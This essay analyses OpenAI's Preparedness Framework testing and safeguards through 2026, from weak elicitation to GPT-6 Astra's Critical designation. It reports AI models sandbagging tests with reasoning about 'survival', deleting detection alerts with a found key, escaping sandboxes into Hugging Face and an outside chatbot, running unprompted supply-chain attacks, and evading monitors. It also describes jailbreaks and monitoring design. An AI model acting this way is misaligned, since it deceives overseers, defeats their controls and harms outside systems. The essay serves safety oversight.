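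**Weak elicitation.** On a multiple-choice test of hands-on biology knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains an apparent dip in its score. The company corrects for this by counting refusals as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This cautious fix works because refusals are easy to identify, but it is harder to tell when a model has attempted a question without using its full ability.

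Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra, had a related problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model often gave up or asked for hints before solving a challenge, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular restarted it each time it stopped. Recording those early stops as failures would have lowered the model's scores.

A test can also leave out help that an attacker would have. In its CVE-Bench runs, OpenAI withheld the source code of the web applications. An attacker could often read that code, since the benchmark uses open-source software.

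Web browsing creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that a model with internet access may look up the answers to a test and score too high. OpenAI prevented this for GPT-5.3-Codex by turning off browsing on the published-protocol questions, but that also removed a tool that users would normally have, so the resulting score may be too low.

Which model scores higher can depend on the test setup. Of the 11 Cyber Range scenarios with a listed result for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and the older GPT-5.2-thinking passed 7. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time and GPT-5.2-thinking 100%. Irregular used its own agent software for the comparison, which may account for part of the difference. But OpenAI had not classed GPT-5.2-thinking as High in cybersecurity, and a SAG member who saw only one set of results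 could reasonably have reached a different view of it.

**Small samples.** OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, lacked the operational consistency required for High. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The gap is clearer on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, but a model needs only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI warns that its usual method for calculating confidence intervals can make results from very small test sets look more certain than they are.

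A test is saturated when almost every model does well on it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In July 2025, OpenAI said its standard test for disallowed content was saturated. ChatGPT agent scored between 0.988 and 1.000 in every category of that test, which measures refusals. A near-perfect score on it can be falsely reassuring, since the same model's lowest category score on a harder set was 0.803.

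A saturated capability test flags every model, so it doesn't directly cause a miss, but staff may get used to the flags and begin to discount them. OpenAI has replaced or extended its cyber tests several times since April 2025, partly to remove trivial tasks. These changes are sensible, but they make scores from different years hard to compare.

In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to get past a network's detection system. At first it set off too many alerts to complete the task, but it then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished. After OpenAI fixed this oversight in the test, the model failed the scenario, and the published table shows a fail. The unplanned solution may well be more useful than the fail for judging how dangerous the model is. It appears in the system card because OpenAI's staff read through the attempts, which is part of what human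 experts add to a pass rate.

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could under real conditions. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall. The system card does not report how much the sandbagging lowered any score.

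The finding probably didn't affect GPT-5.3-Codex's classification in biology, because OpenAI was already treating it as High. It matters more in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI relied on low scores to rule out High. There is no evidence that the model sandbagged on those tests. But Apollo also found a sharp rise in the model's ability to sabotage AI research tasks, and cautioned that its results may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being incapable.

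The Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging as a research category, an area that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Its potential responses are to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored. To underperform selectively, a model would presumably also need the separate ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and do not cover deployment. Applying the same approach to pre-release tests would give the SAG a concrete reason to distrust a low score.

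### Treating a model as High when in doubt

OpenAI handles much of this uncertainty by acting without waiting for proof. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for a user. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it summarises the High threshold in biology. It still treated the model as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave the same explanation to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI took the same approach to gpt-5-thinking in August.

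OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High may have owed more to judgement than to a jump in ability. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that the model performs similarly to earlier ones such as o3. If that is true of its biology results, OpenAI moved from "below High" to "treated as High" in three months on broadly similar evidence. That would be reasonable as confidence in the earlier classification declined, but it would also mean that an outsider could not have predicted the change from the scores.

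The change was more gradual in cybersecurity. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg on 10 December that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI still judged GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" but below High. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it could no longer rule out High, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

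Public statements can make a precaution sound like a finding. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

The precautionary approach of treating the model as High has a clear advantage over waiting for experts, who may need months to establish whether the model really helps a novice. A company that waits must either delay the release or ship without safeguards. The approach also changes what the experts do. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's human red teamers on biological risk tested the safeguards, which makes sense once the company has decided to act as if the model has the capability.

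Legitimate users bear part of the burden of false alarms. In the illustrative calculation, two-thirds of the flagged models are harmless, and a developer that treated every flagged model as High would restrict those harmless models unnecessarily. GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards can send risky requests to a less capable model, and people who often use its advanced cyber functions must verify their identity. The burden is much greater at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

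Treating flagged models as High as a precaution doesn't help with models that the automated tests miss. OpenAI took this precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber benchmarks. If weak elicitation or sandbagging had pushed one score below its threshold, the same reasoning could have led the company to rule out High. In the illustrative calculation, the precaution protects against errors among the 5.4 models that the screen flags, but not the 0.2 it misses. Lower thresholds or expert checks of cleared models would address those misses.

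It also deprives OpenAI of a way to improve its tests. To learn whether a benchmark detects dangerous models, the company needs some models that it knows are dangerous, so it can't use a model that it classified as High only as a precaution. An occasional Deep Dive after a precautionary classification would therefore be worthwhile, even though it would not change the safeguards for that release.

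### Harms without an automated test

The process begins with a test score, so it works poorly for harms that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure. Without a suitable evaluation, a model has no indicative threshold to reach, and the Capabilities Report may contain nothing that would prompt the SAG to call in experts.

In version 2, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories, explaining that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. The potential harm is plainly severe, so their absence from the tracked categories is a poor measure of their importance. Long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is also a research category. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these areas, but the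 mandatory suite does not have to cover them.

OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it says its approach to assessing this risk is still at an early stage and argues that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing beforehand. This is plausible for organised influence campaigns, because they involve many accounts and unfold over time. It is less convincing for manipulation within a single private conversation, where there may be no wider pattern to detect.

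The SAG could still request expert testing of any of these risks, since the definition of a Deep Dive includes any activity the SAG requests. But someone would have to suspect a problem first. OpenAI's testers found GPT-4o's voice imitation without an automated score to direct them to it. A rule could preserve some of this undirected testing by requiring a short open-ended session with outside experts for each new flagship model, whatever the automated results.

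## Red teaming the safeguards of a model that reaches a threshold

When OpenAI treats a model as High, it accepts that the model could contribute to severe harm if misused. The remaining question is whether the model's safeguards work, because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

### The Safeguards Report

OpenAI begins by listing the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. For each one, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" that it has to reach. For example, if the danger is a novice who repeatedly asks the model for help with laboratory problems, the safeguard could be a program that monitors conversations, and the threshold could be that it catches 95% of such conversations. The framework contains no efficacy thresholds, so the 95% figure is invented.

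The Safeguards Report includes the results, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the evidence. The SAG reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

System cards contain a public summary of the report. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it withholds details that might help attackers. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little way to judge how close a safeguard came to failing.

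### Three claims about malicious users

OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which could cause harm without anyone asking them to. For malicious users, it aims to show that at least one of three claims covers every known route to severe harm.

The first is robustness, meaning that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI suggests testing this with automated and expert red teaming, and measuring the attackers' success against the resources they used. The resources matter because OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned. A safeguard can still be useful if finding such a jailbreak takes months.

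Usage monitoring is the claim that OpenAI will stop people who do get harmful answers before they can do unacceptable damage. Red teamers would attack each monitoring and review system to find out how much misuse it misses and how often it raises false alarms. They could also try to open many accounts without being noticed. OpenAI also suggests measuring how quickly its human reviewers work and how long it takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak.

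Under trust-based access, OpenAI argues that the people who can use a capability won't misuse it. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw can be used in an attack. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted security workers. An attacker who took over a vetted account would face much weaker restrictions, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it considers. Yet the only test the framework's appendix suggests for OpenAI's claim about trusted users is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. Red teamers could also try to pass the vetting under a false identity or take over a consenting tester's account.

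A simple calculation shows that the claims support one another. Suppose an attacker needs five harmful answers, and OpenAI closes an account whenever its monitor catches a request that got past the model's refusals. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting all five answers before running out of accounts.

| Share of these requests that the monitor catches | One account | Twenty accounts |
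|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 99.9% |

With one account and the better monitor, the attacker has to succeed five times in a row, with a one in ten chance each time. Twenty accounts allow for many more failed attempts, so it is worth testing how easily an attacker can open new ones. The second row could describe a monitor that catches 90% of ordinary harmful requests but is often fooled by the same disguises that fool the model. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely, but only attacks on the whole system can show whether that has worked.

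### Why OpenAI stopped repeating capability tests

Under the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI assessed safeguards by rerunning the capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. A lower score suggested that the safeguards had reduced the danger. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" without explaining why, and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard.

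The likely problem is that the questions in a capability test are worded plainly, while an attacker disguises them. On a 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%. Under the old method, the lower score would have looked like evidence that the safeguards worked. The model did refuse many of the questions, but the test didn't measure whether it would answer them if someone used a jailbreak.

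GPT-5.6 Sol performed very differently on two sets of severe biology prompts. On a set drawn from synthetic data, real use and red teaming, 94.3% of its responses were safe. On the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, it refused only 10.3%. The 10.3% figure greatly exaggerates the risk to the public product, because the jailbreak set targets earlier GPT models and the test left out the classifiers that protect the product. But the 94.3% figure would be a poor guide to how well the model resists a skilled attacker.

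Repeating a capability test also does not measure protections that work over time. Monitoring might miss a user's first harmful answer but stop the user on the third, and identity checks have no effect on a benchmark score.

### How much of this is binding

The Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards but leaves almost everything about how to demonstrate them flexible. OpenAI describes the tests in the appendix as illustrative and says many of the techniques need further research. Staff must choose some way to measure each safeguard, but it could be a benchmark or data from an earlier release instead of a new round of attacks.

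OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones and little extra stress testing. Outside stress tests remain discretionary, although the company says it "may seek this out in particular" for models above High. OpenAI comes closest to a general promise in the change log, where it says it is giving safety drills less priority because it is moving towards "continuously red-teaming" its safeguards. The framework does not specify how often this will happen or who will do it.

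OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

A developer could therefore comply with the framework without having anyone outside the company attack a High model's safeguards, but in practice OpenAI has done considerably more.

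### Testing from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6

Government testers were already involved when OpenAI first treated models as High in biology. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), an OpenAI update copied by BrainAI Pro, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red teamed ChatGPT agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards, including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT agent's release and three months before GPT-5's. OpenAI described AISI's work as part of a continuing program, with quick feedback between the testers and OpenAI's technical teams.

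Testers in a continuing program can get to know the system and test it again after a fix, which is a clear advantage over a test arranged for each launch. The weakness is that the developer can release a model without waiting for any particular result from the program.

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows why the capability and the safeguards need separate tests. According to Digital Today, the institute reported on 30 April 2026 that the model had an average success rate of 71.4% on its hardest set of hacking tasks. AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The robustness claim therefore failed in the area tested, and OpenAI would have had to rely on its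 other two claims until it fixed the problem.

For the next generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. It also improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks that its own automated red teaming had found.

OpenAI gives a much fuller account of its work on Astra. Over several weeks, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Its internal attackers, both people and programs, could often read the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an outsider. One part of the automated work used an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computing power used by the model under attack.

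OpenAI first repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material decline in Astra's resistance. Systematic variations on known attacks also produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. But when its red teamers searched for new methods, they found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and says it is still testing them against new attacks.

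Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, using people and automated tools. OpenAI gave them a testing interface that showed which stage of the protections had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require an attack to unlock prohibited behaviour and leave the model able to do the relevant work. This is a fairly strong result given the firms' access, but they may still have obtained some prohibited answers. OpenAI's summary omits how long they spent, so readers can't judge the result by the measure the framework suggests, which is success relative to the resources used.

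In biology, SecureBio found that a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that answers short of a refusal vary a lot in risk, so the remaining 17.1% are not all equally dangerous. OpenAI argues that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single answer matters less than the monitor's ability to detect a pattern.

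| Release | Who attacked the safeguards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | CAISI and AISI | Feedback to OpenAI, continuing after launch |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | AISI | Feedback to OpenAI, continuing after launch |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | A universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | New jailbreaks, followed by countermeasures still under test |
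| | Four private firms | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |
| | SecureBio | 17.1% of harmful biology requests not refused |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | OpenAI's attack programs | Better resistance than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly weaker than Astra |

On 1 September, two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. In the same post, it said that it was performing a new wave of red teaming with its latest attackers. OpenAI already had weeks of other evidence, and the new wave may have finished before the release. Still, publishing the conclusion while tests were under way suggests that the company did not expect them to change it. A rule could require the SAG to wait for the final round before making its recommendation, or to record why it did not.

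OpenAI also released Astra with some known gaps in its safeguards. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. But the monitor runs while the model works, so harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work, because it cannot connect the requests to one another.

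### AISI's tests of Astra

AISI ran at least two kinds of test on Astra. The first examined whether people could oversee the model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Monitoring depends partly on reading this reasoning, so a model that can plan harmful actions without writing anything suspicious is harder to catch.

Astra followed AISI's instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so.

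OpenAI published these results in the system card on the day of the release, so it had them early enough to inform its decision. But AISI did not have enough time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it could not answer one of its main questions. Those tests are the most relevant to how customers use Astra.

The second test examined whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack in a simulation without being asked to. Such an attack tampers with software that other people depend on. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks unasked more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

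AISI published its post 25 days after Astra's release began, but ran the test earlier. The Next Web reports that AISI used a pre-release version of the model. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from the software security company Socket, had described the test by 8 September, so at least some of the work took place before the release or within five days of it. The use of a pre-release version makes testing before the release more likely, in which case the result could have affected the release decision. Neither date establishes whether the SAG had seen the result when it recommended release.

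The result would not necessarily have justified a delay. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone when used by a customer. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers a separate cyber test, explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions to learn what they can do. The supply-chain test shows what the model may attempt without one layer of protection, but not whether the full set of safeguards would have stopped it.

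It does weaken one of OpenAI's arguments for the release, that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's own test, the models faced extremely hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks of the kind its staff give to models. Socket reports that 34 of Astra's attempts were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

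OpenAI found Astra safer than Sol in its tests, while AISI found the opposite in its own. Both could easily be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden action without learning to avoid another. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that seeing no attacks on its planted shortcuts was limited evidence about other tasks. This is a good argument for letting outsiders design their own scenarios, since a developer's tests tend to cover the failures it already knows about. OpenAI, for example, built the shortcut test after its models attacked Hugging Face.

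AISI has not reported on every OpenAI model. Its list of posts in late November 2026 included none on GPT-6 Cyber, for example.

### When an old stress test still counts

OpenAI reused safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it added on 22 September 2026. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology, like their GPT-5.6 predecessors, and gave them the same safeguards. This is close to the best case for reuse, because GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tests, so the danger was much the same as before.

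OpenAI still ran its jailbreak tests on the new models. GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biology attacks and Luna refused 73.0%, while Astra refused 98.2%. The tests were necessary because models from the same family can differ considerably in how well they resist attack, and Astra's result would have been a misleading guide to Luna's.

Test results carry over to a new model most easily for protections that don't depend on the model, such as account checks. They carry over least for classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI has to train and tune these separately for each model, so a result from an earlier model is weak evidence about the new version. Results for a monitor that reads only text fall in between, because a new model may express the same harmful content differently.

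New attacks can also make a safeguard less effective. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that passed a stress test in January could have been weaker by March, even if the model had not changed. Rerunning stored attacks would not reveal this, because they would not include the new ones. In OpenAI's work on Astra, for example, red teamers found new jailbreaks even though the old ones no longer worked.

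Greater capability can also make an old result inadequate even if it is still accurate. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests might be acceptable when each missed answer saves a novice a few hours, but not when each one contains a working attack on a hardened system. OpenAI would then need a stricter efficacy threshold, and probably a larger test, because measuring a miss rate of 0.1% takes far more attempts than measuring one of 5%. If testers try 100 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and the result would still apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

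A reasonable rule would let OpenAI reuse a stress test when the safeguard, the product and the model's capability level are all essentially unchanged. OpenAI would still have to rerun the stored attacks and spend a fixed amount of effort looking for new ones. It would need a full test by outsiders if any of the three changed, or if someone published an attack that works on similar systems. Sol and Luna would probably qualify for the shorter process, but Astra would not, because it moved to Critical in cybersecurity.

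## Tests required during training and internal use

A test just before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late to prevent harm the model causes during training, evaluation or internal use. OpenAI changed its rules for these stages a great deal between July and November 2026, mostly through blog posts.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety measures, most of the activity came from a research model the company had no plans to release. A rule that requires tests only before release would not have applied to that model.

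Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI wrote in its post of 1 September that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Customers were therefore using models under tighter control than some of the company's own researchers were. This gap is partly unavoidable because researchers have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but it makes isolation and monitoring more important. At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. A developer that bases its precautions on how dangerous it expects a model to be will take too few with the models it underestimates.

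OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more tightly than before, according to 日本時事新聞. Researchers handle models that have not finished their safety training. They sometimes run these models on a larger scale than a public product would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, a model also takes a huge number of actions that no person reviews individually.

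Once OpenAI lets employees use a model outside the isolated environment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. If it misbehaves, it could damage the systems OpenAI relies on to build and monitor other models.

There is still a good argument for letting staff use a model early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Internal use served as a test here, so a rule that kept staff from using the model until every other test was complete would have delayed the discovery of these failures. It seems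 better to require some tests before staff use the model, and to restrict what the model can access at first.

### What version 2 requires before release

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to evaluate a checkpoint during development only if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release. This requirement depends on the same kind of prediction that failed in July, and the framework does not specify which point in training the checkpoint should come from.

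Testing more often during training lets a developer learn sooner that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose training lasts twelve weeks, the model crosses a threshold at a random moment during it, and the tests always detect a crossing. With one test at the end, the developer learns of the crossing six weeks late on average. Adding a test halfway through cuts the average delay to three weeks, and testing every two weeks cuts it to one. The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework called for an evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, which would at least have fixed some of the test dates in advance.

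A model that reaches High in any tracked area needs stronger security controls while OpenAI develops it, such as strict limits on who can access it. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI does not define "large-scale", so it is unclear whether a trial with a few hundred employees would count.

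The framework is also unclear about which models the duty covers. It lists the duty for every model that is High in cybersecurity, but the risk described beside it involves a model that can also act for long periods without human direction. OpenAI could read that ability as a second condition, and whether it is one later became an issue in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

To show that the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has to cover every known way in which the model could cause severe harm by itself. It can do so with any of five claims:

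- the model cannot carry out such tasks on its own;
- it applies human values consistently, even in new situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and programs supervising it will detect and stop harmful actions;
- it lacks the access it would need.

Red teaming could test most of these claims. To test the model's values, red teamers can build situations designed to elicit deceptive or harmful behavior. To test supervision, they can train a hostile agent, or act as one themselves, and measure how often the monitors catch it. The framework's appendix also suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past a weaker copy of the security controls. If it fails, the real controls should probably hold, and if it succeeds, OpenAI has some warning before the model can defeat them. These evaluations may miss faults that exist only in the real system,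 such as a misconfigured service.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little to these duties. Under it, OpenAI assesses risks from models it has released and "in some cases" from internal use, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

The strictest rule, which applies at the Critical level in each of the three tracked areas, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework does not include that standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

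On its own, the halt clause would let OpenAI resume work as soon as it had written the standard down. A separate passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Neither passage commits OpenAI to publishing the standard or having outsiders test the safeguards before work resumes.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

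On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

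On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure environments, and was giving priority to safety and alignment work. In the same post, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

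OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI based the designation on both automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it discovered new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed attacks that used them. These assessments were important because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected real systems, which a benchmark of known flaws doesn't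 test.

Whether OpenAI complied with the halt clause depends on when the clause took effect. If it took effect with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI had already set stricter requirements and could argue that it had no reason to stop. If it took effect on 7 August, then on a strict reading all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but some continued. The earlier date fits better with OpenAI's own practice, since it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it could not rule that level out. OpenAI could still reply that it began specifying stronger controls on 7 August and paused any work that did not meet them. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on counting those controls as a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not call them that.

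OpenAI expected to update the framework first, but it released Astra under version 2 and does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but this one gave readers good reason to think they would see the rules for a Critical model before such a model existed.

### The standard OpenAI used in its place

OpenAI came closest to publishing a Critical standard in its post of 1 September. It wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. This second requirement applies during development as well as after release.

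OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for either objective, so an outsider can't tell how often a monitor is allowed to miss an unauthorised action, or how much effort an attack must take before OpenAI considers the safeguards robust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use, which presumably means that staff can't use a model until it passes. This is a firmer rule than anything in version 2 on staff use, but the overview does not explain what a pass requires.

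OpenAI's results suggest that it should not rely too heavily on monitoring. The safety overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI's testers asked Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The testers had requested this behaviour, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But monitors are meant for cases where alignment fails, so the results are still evidence of how well they would work in those cases.

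OpenAI said it planned the rewrite because of the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. The revision would bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and OpenAI intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. This explanation is plausible, since the company was still learning about the problem and a detailed standard written in August might have needed changes by October. However, it could have published an interim standard with explicit pass marks and then revised it.

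Critics see OpenAI's culture as a deeper problem than an out-of-date document. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the charge, because they delayed its most important work. But the longest pauses came after models had reached outside systems, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI's rules would have stopped the work in time.

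### Safety cases and reviews between stages

A second breach of the research environment, on 20 September, tested the August rules. An agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

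Under the August rules, the teams on call had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI "expected" them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an immediate halt, which is firmer than OpenAI's wording. The September alert presumably had top priority, since it involved an escape to the internet. If so, the pause came about two hours late.

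OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction. OpenAI now also stops the work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, which is probably the more useful change.

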